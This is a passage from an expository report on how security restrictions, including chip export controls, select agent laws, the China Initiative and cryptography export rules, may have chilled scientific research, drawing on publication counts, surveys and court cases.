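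Controls can also send business to other countries. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied US restrictions on semiconductor exports to China between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Equipment exports from the foreign suppliers they studied increased by 66 percent on average. American equipment exports did not clearly fall, so the increase was not simply displacement. Chinese companies may have been stocking up in case the rules became stricter.

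American exporters seem to lose more than the sales that the controls forbid. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected firms also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Some may have become more cautious about lawful sales, but losing a large market could also have left them with less money to pursue other customers.

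These results do not measure how many scientific papers export controls prevented. A company that loses a supplier may do more research to replace the missing product, as the Chinese importers apparently did, but a university laboratory that loses a foreign partner has less to gain from reproducing what the partner already knew. Companies also have reasons to keep their discoveries secret, so they could spend more on research without publishing more.

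### The missing evidence on academic research

Most direct evidence about universities comes from individual cases. In 2020, after the United States added two universities in Harbin, China, to the Entity List, their students lost access to MATLAB, an American program widely used in engineering. Lew and Xue report in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software* that the students said they had alternatives, including open-source software. This direct effect of the listing was perhaps modest.

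A milder restriction better shows how a chill might arise. In April 2019 the Commerce Department placed Renmin and Tongji, two leading Chinese universities, on its Unverified List of buyers whose use of American exports it has been unable to check. ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* explains that American universities could still work with them. To send them controlled items, however, American universities needed the Chinese university's written promise to comply with US rules, and they could no longer use some general exceptions to the license requirement. ChinaFile predicted that even these limits would discourage new partnerships, but did not test the prediction.

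One way to test whether security rules reduced research collaboration with China is to see if it fell most in the fields with the clearest military uses. To make this comparison, *The Securitization of Science* sorts Chinese research into fields of high, medium and low dual-use potential, with yearly data from 2018 to 2022. The sorting is coarse, and the comparison can show only whether the pattern across fields is consistent with an effect of security rules. It can't separate the effect of export controls from the effects of visa limits, investigations of scientists or the pandemic, all of which affected the same partnerships in those years.

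The effect of export controls on academic publishing remains unmeasured. Researchers could get closer to measuring it by comparing newly listed Chinese universities with similar unlisted ones, before and after each listing. They would also need to separate papers that depended on controlled equipment or knowledge from papers that did not. A fall in papers that depended on controlled items could be a direct effect of the controls, while a fall in other work, such as joint mathematics papers, would suggest that American partners were avoiding the institution altogether.

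### AI chips, model weights and joint research

The United States has used export controls, mainly on chips, to slow China's development of advanced AI. The fundamental research exclusion offers little protection against these rules because it covers knowledge and software but not equipment. A scientist may be allowed to publish a training method but not to send a foreign colleague the chips needed to try it.

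In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls on chips to cover some model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations if their weights were private. It exempted published weights, following the same logic as the fundamental research exclusion.

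The rule would have directly affected few academic researchers, because universities could not afford a training run of that size. It could have affected outsiders who wanted to study a company's private model closely, since the company might have needed a license to send them the weights abroad. But in May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Researchers had little time to change their behavior, and companies already had commercial reasons to guard their weights.

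Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2025, went much further. It would ban trade in AI technology with China and forbid Americans to conduct AI research there or with a range of Chinese organizations. It could outlaw joint projects even if the partners intended to publish everything. Congress did not pass the bill that year. Even a bill that hasn't passed can make people cautious, as uncertainty about future policy may have done in stem cell research, but nobody has shown that this one did.

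The latest restriction concerns remote access to computing power. Chinese developers had been renting time on advanced American chips in data centers outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data center operators may refuse smaller or academic customers in China if checking who is behind an order is too hard, much as American exporters reportedly did after 2007.

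No one has shown that the weights rule, the Senate bill or the remote-access rule has affected published AI research. The weights rule was withdrawn before it could have much influence, and the remote-access rule is only weeks old, too recent for any effect to appear in publication counts.

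## Publication counts before and after the US select agent laws

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted papers on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus published before and after Congress tightened the select agent laws in 2001 and 2002. The number of papers rose, but the number per dollar of funding fell steeply. It is still unclear how much of that fall the laws caused. Nobody has measured academic publishing before and after an export control.

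### What the laws require

In 1995, no US law prohibited a private citizen from acquiring plague bacteria. That year Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of them on a forged letterhead (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

Congress responded in 1996 with a law that created the select agent list. Laboratories had to register if they shipped or received a listed agent, but not if they only stored one. After someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, infecting 22 people and killing five, the FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax bacteria. The government's list was probably incomplete because of this gap in the law.

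Under the Patriot Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002, a laboratory that holds anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must now register and accept inspections. It must also submit the names and fingerprints of everyone who needs access, which the Justice Department checks. The law denies access to some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, users of illegal drugs, and most citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism. Laboratories must keep detailed inventories, and the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, approves and tracks every shipment. Anyone who knowingly possesses a type or quantity of biological agent that is not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose can go to prison for up to ten years.

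Since 2012, anthrax and Ebola have also been in a top tier of agents, which laboratories must protect with extra barriers, alarms and ongoing staff assessments. These rules mainly govern who may hold a pathogen, but the CDC must also approve certain experiments in advance. It turned down 60 between 2006 and 2013, according to *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* (Aftergood, 2015).

### More papers, but fewer per dollar

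Dias and colleagues used *Klebsiella pneumoniae* as a comparison, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and other infections but is not a select agent. They left out papers that the rules could not affect, such as review articles, and took funding figures from two databases of research grants.

After 2002, the yearly number of papers on anthrax and Ebola increased markedly. More scientists wrote them, and more organizations worked together. But funding grew faster than the number of papers, as the averages reported by Morse show:

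| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

*Klebsiella* research also became more expensive, although the select agent rules did not apply to it. To remove whatever affected all three fields, one can divide each fall by the fall for *Klebsiella*:

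- Anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7
- Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5

If anthrax research had followed the same trend as *Klebsiella* research, it would have produced about 11 papers per million dollars after 2002 instead of 3, and Ebola research would have produced about 9 instead of 6. Dias and colleagues' main estimate, that select agent research became two to five times as expensive, is close to the uncorrected figures.

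The Ebola result is fragile because it depends on comparing the changes by division. Subtraction, as in a simple difference-in-differences, makes the loss disappear, because Ebola research lost 8 papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research lost 9. Division is the better choice here because the fields started from different levels. It also gives the same result whether the measure is papers per million dollars or dollars per paper. Subtraction gives the opposite result when the measure is dollars per paper, because the cost of an Ebola paper rose by about $95,000 and that of a *Klebsiella* paper by about $20,000. The anthrax loss appears with either method.

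### The money that came with the rules

Even the corrected figures do not isolate the effect of the rules. Morse objects that Dias and colleagues did not consider what kind of research the money paid for. Laboratory animals, especially primates, had become more expensive, and so had animal studies in the two highest-security types of laboratory. If anthrax researchers moved from test tubes to monkeys to test vaccines, each paper would cost more regardless of the rules. Morse also points out that universities were making scientists pay more of their own salaries out of grants. This is a weaker objection to the corrected figures, because the change should have affected *Klebsiella* researchers too.

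Morse worked at the CDC and had co-chaired the committee that designed the original 1996 scheme, so he was partly defending his own work. But his main point is sound, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft.

The anthrax letters led to a large increase in research funding as well as new rules. From 2003, the government supported 11 regional centers for research on biodefense and emerging diseases. According to the National Academies, the centers involved nearly 500 lead scientists, most of them new to biodefense. The number of high-security laboratories also grew after 2001, as the National Research Council notes in *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*. Publications rise well after spending does, because newcomers need time to learn the work and new laboratories take time to open.

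This delay alone could produce a large fall in papers per dollar. Suppose a field publishes 17 papers a year on $1 million, its funding rises to $5 million, and new projects take three years to produce a paper. For those three years, the field still publishes 17 papers a year, or 3.4 per million dollars. That fall is almost as large as the one in the anthrax figures, even though the example involves no new rule. The delay has less effect when the later average covers more years.

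The extra money also makes the rise in publications poor evidence that the rules did no harm. It pushed anthrax research output up and may have hidden a loss caused by the rules, whereas in gun research fear and a loss of funding both pushed output down. World events also affect publication counts. In *Publications in PubMed on Ebola and the 2014 outbreak*, Ballabeni and Boggio (2015) found that the epidemic in West Africa led to about 13 times as many publications with Ebola in the title in 2014 as in 2013.

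The rules took up time and money. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that researchers told Casman they were paying for guards, cameras and walls out of research funds, and that some said the paperwork made their work take twice as long. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said it had taken her about a month to get clearance for the Ebola laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a new arrival needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security training laboratory. The Army's own additional rules caused some of that delay.

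If work takes twice as long with the same staff, each paper costs about twice as much. That would more than explain the corrected Ebola figure of 1.5, but only about half of the corrected anthrax figure of 3.7. Other estimates of the burden are lower. In a later study, one select agent researcher said paperwork took 20 to 25 percent of his time, which by itself would raise the cost of a paper by no more than a third. The new money and the change in the type of research therefore probably account for a good part of the fall for anthrax.

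Most of the burden in these figures came from complying with the rules, since the scientists went ahead with their projects. A chilling effect would show up as abandoned projects and partnerships.

### Foreign partners and new scientists

Joint papers by American and foreign scientists became more common in Ebola research but declined in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is odd because the select agent rules apply mainly to such bacteria. American scientists may have grown wary of foreign partners even for work the rules did not restrict, which would be a chilling effect. But the new funding may also have drawn them to projects with virulent strains, and joint papers from those projects would not be counted here. Dias and colleagues also found that some foreign institutions disappeared from the partnerships while collaboration with others intensified.

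In telephone interviews, researchers told Dias and colleagues that the rules had made their partnerships slower and more tedious, especially when they needed to send samples abroad, but had not ended them. Other countries also created obstacles. Hensley had been trying for nine months to get a German institute's sample of the virus that killed a US soldier in Afghanistan. She said other countries had copied the American rules, and their scientists had become hesitant to share.

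Allowing for funding, there was an influx of new authors into select agent research after 2002 but not into *Klebsiella* research, even though several prominent scientists announced that they would give up select agents rather than comply with the laws. Many of the new authors soon left, and turnover rose among select agent authors but not among *Klebsiella* authors. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. A sudden expansion would attract many such students, so high turnover does not prove that the rules drove people away.

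Research on the pathogens spread to more institutions, and military laboratories collaborated more than before the laws. Some people had feared that a few well-equipped institutions would control access to the pathogens.

### Laboratories that gave up their pathogens

Publication counts are less informative about laboratories that got rid of their samples. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that in December 2002 the government expected the new rules to affect more than 1,500 institutions and to cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year. Morse counts just over 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012. The forecast may have been too high, but many laboratories may also have decided that their samples were not worth the trouble.

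Other scientists have suggested that many owners destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them. Morse replies that the select agent program tried to find new owners for unwanted collections, and that nobody knows how many would have been lost anyway for lack of money. The rules also covered some diseases that were already common. Wilkie describes in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* how the rules halted a study of why valley fever, a fungal lung disease, was spreading in the Arizona desert. The fungus was off the select agent list by 2015.

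Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, later asked laboratories directly why they left. They criticize most earlier studies for not separating the effects of the rules from those of changes in funding. They spoke to too few people to say how common any response was, but their examples include reasons that publication counts do not record.

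According to program records, 27 institutions withdrew their registrations in 2015 and 16 in 2016, leaving 276. The total fell by 15 in 2016, so almost no new ones can have joined that year. Some of those that left had changed their research or moved it elsewhere, while others wanted less paperwork. University staff told Berger and colleagues that they had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years but were still hiring people to study tuberculosis, which also requires a high-security laboratory. This suggests that the select agent rules reduced hiring, rather than a general loss of interest in dangerous microbes.

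Listing the SARS virus as a select agent in 2012 had a more visible effect. Laboratories had to improve their security or give up their stocks, and many SARS researchers closed their programs and moved to unlisted pathogens. One researcher, who already knew the rules from working with another select agent, switched mainly to avoid the administrative work. Seven years later, a related coronavirus caused the Covid-19 pandemic, though nobody has shown what the abandoned programs would have contributed.

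Berger and colleagues also found deterrence that more closely fits the definition of a chilling effect. Veterinary laboratories that are not registered to handle select agents may find one while testing sick animals. The law exempts them if they document the discovery within seven days. Even so, some stopped testing for diseases caused by select agents because they worried about paperwork, liability and penalties for mistakes. Their withdrawal could delay the detection of an outbreak, a delay that biodefense programs are partly meant to prevent.

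A 2017 rule on killed samples shows how institutions can make a restriction stricter. In 2015, investigators discovered that military laboratories had been sending out anthrax samples that might still be alive. The government then required laboratories to prove that their killing methods worked but set no precise standard. Some university safety committees, afraid of seeming careless, demanded extremely strict evidence or hesitated to approve any method, much as Calfee and Craswell's model of vague rules would predict. Nearly a year later, several virus laboratories still could not take killed samples out of their high-security rooms for further experiments. Validation cost from about $100,000 for two less dangerous agents to several million dollars for many methods and agents, and laboratories paid for it from their research budgets.

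### What the rules may have prevented

Morse reports that between 2004 and 2010 laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released select agents and none of theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 transfers, and the FBI concluded that the shipping company had destroyed the package. There are no comparable records from before the laws, so these figures do not show that the rules prevented any thefts. The laws do make it easier to prosecute someone like Harris, and the government now knows much more about who holds which agents.

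People can still get many of these pathogens without stealing them. Anthrax and plague bacteria occur naturally in the United States, and a person with some training could isolate them. Controls are more useful for smallpox virus, which no longer circulates. Background checks also have limits against insiders. The FBI identified the sender of the 2001 letters as Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease institute for about 30 years. A search for criminal convictions is unlikely to stop someone like him, so the government added the continuing staff assessments in 2012.

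Wells, Grisham and Parker (*Trimming tiers*, 2025) point out that the government has no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce the risk. They also think the government expects, and may want, the rules to discourage some laboratories from working with these agents. There is a case for this, since anthrax could be stolen from fewer places if fewer laboratories held it.

Wells and colleagues argue that discouraging research can keep a pathogen dangerous, because vaccines and treatments would make it less of a threat and a listed pathogen is harder to study. They would prefer the government to use the list to set research priorities, with public targets for each pathogen that scientists could meet to have it removed. No such public targets exist, and the only changes to the top tier between 2012 and mid-2025 were two additions.

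## What scientists say in surveys and interviews

Publication counts show what select agent researchers published under the new laws, but not which projects they gave up. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* cites a 2006 survey by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in which all 28 respondents said they had dropped at least one select agent project because of the regulations and had ended or changed an international collaboration. But about 12,000 people were working with select agents at the time, and the 28 who chose to answer questions about the regulations may not resemble the rest. In a much larger survey in 2007, only 24 percent of respondents who had worked with select agents reported changing their research, although the question was different.

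### Life scientists who worried about misuse

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, ran the 2007 survey with the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies. According to the council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009), they emailed 10,000 randomly selected life scientists who were AAAS members. Of these, 1,570 completed the questionnaire and 384 answered part of it.

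One question asked whether they had changed how they did research because they feared that someone might deliberately misuse it for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered, 260, or 15 percent, had made at least one change:

| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about their research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided not to collaborate with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
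| Decided not to seek funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left a research area altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided not to submit a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Most of the committee in charge of the survey had expected fewer scientists to report changes. In an informal poll at a biosecurity conference in 2008, 43 of 59 people guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had made such changes. The American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use research, and only six had been changed or left unpublished as a result. That number may be low because, according to the survey, scientists made many of their changes before there was a manuscript to screen.

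Too few people replied for the 15 percent to represent all life scientists, as the National Research Council warns. People who work on biodefense were probably more likely to answer. If the 260 who reported changes were the only people among the 10,000 invited who had changed anything, the share would be only 2.6 percent.

The figure also doesn't measure a chilling effect, because the question was about misuse, not rules. A scientist who keeps quiet about a method because a terrorist might use it is doing what biosecurity policy is supposed to encourage. Respondents who considered their own work dual-use were more than three times as likely as the others to have made a change (38 percent against 11 percent), as one would expect of sensible caution. Still, Ronald Atlas, the committee's chair, said in the press release *Survey samples life scientists' views on 'dual use' research and bioterrorism*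 (2009) that some scientists might be overreacting, for example by excluding foreigners from their laboratories. A few respondents had described foreign students and researchers as a security threat.

### Topics that no rule forbids

For *Forbidden Knowledge* (2005), Kempner, Perlis and Merz first planned to survey how often scientists avoid sensitive subjects. They dropped the survey after ten pilot interviews because few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research, and they concluded that researchers "had little insight into what they do not do, and why." This problem affects every survey on the subject and could make chilling effects look smaller than they are.

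In one study, 41 researchers, mostly from highly ranked university departments in fields such as microbiology, neuroscience and sociology, gave interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but the researchers said informal pressure affected them more. Critics had attacked the work of 42 percent of them. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups.

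Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in a longer article also titled *Forbidden Knowledge*, analyzed the same interviews and found that the constraint researchers mentioned most often was the mere expectation of punishment. One addiction researcher thought that giving cocaine users vouchers when their urine tested clean worked very well as a treatment. The researcher's laboratory had repeatedly discussed studying it but decided not to, because they expected the public to object to paying addicts. Asked whether anything had prompted this fear, the researcher called it "an intuitive sense." Another researcher knew of a colleague who had lost state funding for a study of controlled drinking by alcoholics and had left the field.

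Scientists hear such stories within their field and learn what to avoid, which fits Penney's theory that chilling effects are mostly conformity. Some of the pressure also comes from other scientists. In the same interviews, 39 percent said they or their colleagues had dropped or withheld research that contradicted accepted views in their discipline. These percentages do not describe scientists in general, because the interviewers chose fields known for controversy and fewer than half of the people they approached took part.

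Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied the aftermath of a 2003 political threat to NIH grants. That July, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed canceling five grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. In October, a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, mostly for work on sexual behavior, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and nobody lost any funding.

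Two to three years later, Kempner surveyed the 162 researchers whom the politicians or the list had singled out, and 82 replied. Because of the controversy:

- 51 percent had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "sex workers" from the titles and summaries of later grant proposals.
- 17 percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them.
- 7 percent had reframed their studies, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people with minority sexual preferences.
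- Four people had changed their careers. One of them had moved abroad and another had left academic research.

Researchers said that NIH staff often advised them to change the wording. If so, the agency publicly defended the grants and then helped researchers disguise later ones. About 10 percent of respondents said the attack had made them more determined to finish and publicize their research, but they also censored their proposals.

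The 17 percent who dropped studies were about 14 people. Even if none of the people who didn't reply had dropped a study, those 14 would be 9 percent of everyone singled out. That is a considerable response to a threat, given that no one lost a grant. No new rule had caused them to drop the studies, so better wording in a regulation would not have brought the studies back.

Kempner had no comparison group, however, and scientists often drop proposals they expect a funder to dislike. She counted only changes that respondents attributed to the controversy, but she acknowledges that this does not prove the controversy caused them. It is also unclear whether the people who replied were unusually fearful. Three people declined to take part because they worried their answers might be subpoenaed, while eight were enthusiastic about the study.

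### Scientists of Chinese descent

The investigations of scientists with ties to China, which Jia and colleagues linked to a fall in citations, also led to large surveys. For *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent*, Lee and Li (2021) worked with the Committee of 100, a nonprofit of Chinese Americans. They sent questionnaires to every scientist with a Chinese name at 83 American universities and to a random sample of other scientists there, and 1,949 replied.

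Among respondents whose recent research had involved China, 19.5 percent of those of Chinese descent had ended or suspended a collaboration there early, compared with 11.9 percent of the others. In total, about 98 people, or 16 percent, had done so. About 60 of them, or roughly one in ten of all respondents with recent research involving China, did so to distance themselves from their partners because of the China Initiative. Travel bans or visa problems were a reason for 38, and 16 said their university had advised them to stop. Some gave more than one reason. Among respondents of Chinese descent, 41 percent had limited communication with their partners in China, compared with 13 percent of the others.

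Respondents who thought their university discouraged work with China were more likely to have limited communication (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations with feeling racially profiled by the government (0.25) and fearing government surveillance (0.22) were weaker. This pattern is consistent with cautious universities making their scientists more cautious, though respondents who had already limited communication may have remembered their university's warnings better.

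In written comments, some scientists described caution that went beyond what the rules required. A genetics professor with NIH funding, who was not Asian, had avoided even collaborations that were unrelated to the NIH project and funded by Chinese agencies. An engineering postdoc was avoiding "hot research topics" and choosing safer ones.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities, conducted in the winter of 2021–2022 for the Asian American Scholar Forum. The group was founded after the government arrested Gang Chen, an MIT engineer. The government dropped all the charges against him a year later. In the survey, 42 percent of respondents were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to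 avoid applying for more.

Eighty-four percent of the people who wanted to avoid federal grants said they feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. This fear is close to Schauer's account of why people give up lawful activities. Two-thirds worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

Xie and colleagues caution that their results probably exaggerate the harm. The invitations went out through professional and alumni associations, and people who felt harmed by the China Initiative had more reason to answer. Respondents also knew the purpose of the survey, and they feared more than the investigations. When asked why they felt unsafe as researchers, 67 percent cited government investigations and 65 percent cited anti-Asian hate and violence.

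### What people say and what they do

Xie and colleagues also looked at actual departures, using publication records to count scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and then moved to institutions in China. There were 715 in 2015, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. They write that the trend "picked up speed" after 2018. The yearly number rose by 428 between 2018 and 2021, compared with 347 in the previous three years, but percentage growth slowed slightly, from 49 percent to 40 percent. The pandemic may have kept some people from moving, and the count leaves out anyone who went to another country or took a job outside research.

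Kempner found a similar gap between attitudes and behavior. A quarter of her respondents said the controversy had made them more likely to seek money outside the NIH, but all but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again. In interviews, they explained that only federal grants could pay for the large studies they wanted to do. Many of the Chinese-American scientists who wish to avoid federal grants may likewise find that they still need them.

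Xie and colleagues analyzed only people who still worked at universities, and surveys of computer security researchers also tend to miss those who have left the field. Kempner partly avoided this problem by starting from a list of names drawn up before anyone had reacted to the controversy, so she was able to find someone whose research career had ended. But there is no list of the students who heard about the controversy and chose another subject.

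An experiment could test people's reactions without relying on their memories. In an online survey published in 2017, Penney used vignettes (short descriptions of imaginary situations) to ask internet users how they would respond to various laws, kinds of surveillance and legal threats. Government surveillance and legal notices addressed to the respondent personally deterred respondents most. People also said they would be more careful if someone in their social network received a notice. This supports the idea that other people's bad experiences can have a chilling effect, but the respondents were predicting their own behavior, and the decisions were not about research.

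No published randomized experiment appears to test whether a restriction deters scientists from lawful research. Researchers could show scientists the same proposal with different versions of a rule, assigned at random, and ask whether they would submit it. A funding agency could measure behavior instead of intentions by sending a clear explanation of a vague rule to a random half of its grantees and then comparing what the two halves applied to do.

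### Can people fear rules they don't know?

In 2017 the National Academies found that most life scientists seem to have "little awareness of issues related to biosecurity." Students rarely learn about dual-use research in their courses unless they work with select agents. A rule cannot directly deter scientists who have never heard of it, so this lack of awareness is a serious objection to claims that biosecurity policy has chilled biology as a whole.

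The 2007 survey also found signs of confusion. It described seven kinds of experiment that a US advisory board had said might need special review, such as making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Of the 82 respondents doing such experiments, 30 percent did not consider their research dual-use. A quarter of all respondents said they had worked with select agents, although probably fewer than 10 percent of American life scientists could legally do so at the time. Some had done the work before registration became compulsory or had used exempt amounts of a toxin, but others may not have known which agents were on the list.

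The rules could still strongly chill the work of the few scientists they affect, even though life scientists in general know little about them. Anyone who works with select agents has to know about the registration and background checks. University officials can also stop a project even if the scientist running it knows nothing about the rules.

Partial knowledge of restrictions may deter people more than ignorance or full understanding. In Lee and Li's survey, about a quarter of the scientists of Chinese descent said their university had given them no clear guidelines on reporting conflicts of interest. These scientists could easily have heard that colleagues were under investigation for failing to report foreign ties, yet not have known what they had to report themselves.

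## Case histories from cryptography and computer security

Cryptography and computer security have detailed records of individual cases because several disputes went to court, and the parties had to produce letters, dates and sworn statements.

### A warning letter in 1977

Governments had cryptography, the science of secret writing, mostly to themselves until the 1970s, when academics began to publish powerful new ways to encrypt messages. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Foreign governments could use the new methods to hide their messages, and the research might alert them to weaknesses in the methods they already used. It might also expose American codes, which stayed in service for decades. Wallerstein reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) that the NSA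 was then working on codes meant to last through 2030.

In July 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers was preparing a symposium that included several important cryptography papers. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that presenting them might expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. The agency's director denied trying to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

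The symposium went ahead and the government did nothing. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give the work legal backing, but the papers were not withheld.

The government briefly suppressed two inventions. In 1978 George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee received a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted Davida's order within a few months and the engineers' order that October.

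### The NSA asks to see papers first

The NSA also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 it reviewed proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF). It told the NSF that publishing the probable results would harm national security, and it suggested that both men ask the NSA for money instead.

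The NSF funded them both anyway. But Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classification and to withhold them for up to 60 days during review. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to this wording, and Rivest did not get his grant until September 1981, nine months after Adleman. The research went ahead, so the measurable effect was a delay.

A committee of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel considered requiring authors to submit all cryptography papers to the agency before publication, but proposed voluntary review instead. Authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and could ignore the agency's advice. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction.

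Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA worried instead that an author might publish a major breakthrough without consulting it. Two objections in 46 papers suggest a light burden, but the count leaves out anyone who avoided a topic to keep from attracting the NSA's attention. Cryptography was also unusually easy to review, because its few dozen researchers published fewer than 100 papers a year and the NSA had the expertise to judge them.

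### Bernstein v. United States

The compromise covered papers but not software, which the government still controlled as a munition. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in a paper and in source code, the human-readable text of a program. He later added instructions in English. The department replied that he would need a license to export any of the three.

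For almost three years, officials told Bernstein that he needed permission to publish the paper. After he sued in 1995, the department finally explained that the rules did not restrict it. An official's mistaken answer had caused about as clear a chilling effect as the record contains.

By the time an appeals court ruled in Bernstein's favor in May 1999, the Commerce Department had taken over the export controls. Its rules required a license to export source code on a floppy disk, but not to export the same code in print. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for a divided court that this discretion was "boundless" and that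 the rules had "effectively chilled" Bernstein and other scientists.

The evidence for a wider chill was limited. One witness, Peter Junger, said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules. As evidence of self-censorship across the field, Fletcher cited a report in which software vendors said they avoided criticizing the regulators who controlled their licenses. This shows that vendors were discouraged from complaining more than it shows an effect on research.

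Some people published despite the restrictions. Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991. It spread abroad over the internet, and he came under criminal investigation. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, MIT Press had published the source code as a book to take advantage of the looser rules for print.

Bernstein's victory set no lasting precedent, because the court withdrew the opinion and agreed to hear the case again. Before the rehearing, the government changed the rules. From January 2000, people could post freely available encryption source code online if they notified the government, and companies could sell most consumer encryption products abroad after a single review. The lawsuit probably helped bring about the change, but so did software companies, which had complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors.

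Academic cryptography grew enormously during the two decades of controls. Export rules affected commercial products more than research. They kept strong encryption out of products, including some sold in the United States, because companies preferred to make one version for every market.

### How two other laws reached security research

People who look for security flaws in other companies' products also had to consider two laws written for other purposes. One of them, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access." Congress had hackers in mind, but a researcher who tests a website is also using someone else's computer, usually without asking, and the Act does not say what counts as authorization.

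Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998 to stop people from copying films and music. Section 1201 forbids both breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying technology to break it. Copyright also protects software, so a researcher who bypasses a lock to inspect the code in a car or an insulin pump may violate section 1201 even if she copies nothing.

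Congress included narrow exceptions for encryption research and security testing. Encryption researchers had to try to get permission first, and security testers had to have it. Companies can also sue under both laws, so the company whose product has the flaw is often the one best placed to threaten the researcher.

### The threat against Edward Felten's team

In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, challenged the public to defeat several technologies for controlling digital music. Most were watermarks, signals hidden in a recording. Contestants could win money if they signed over their rights and kept their methods secret. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, formed a team that took part but turned down the money. A workshop in Pittsburgh accepted the team's paper for April 2001.

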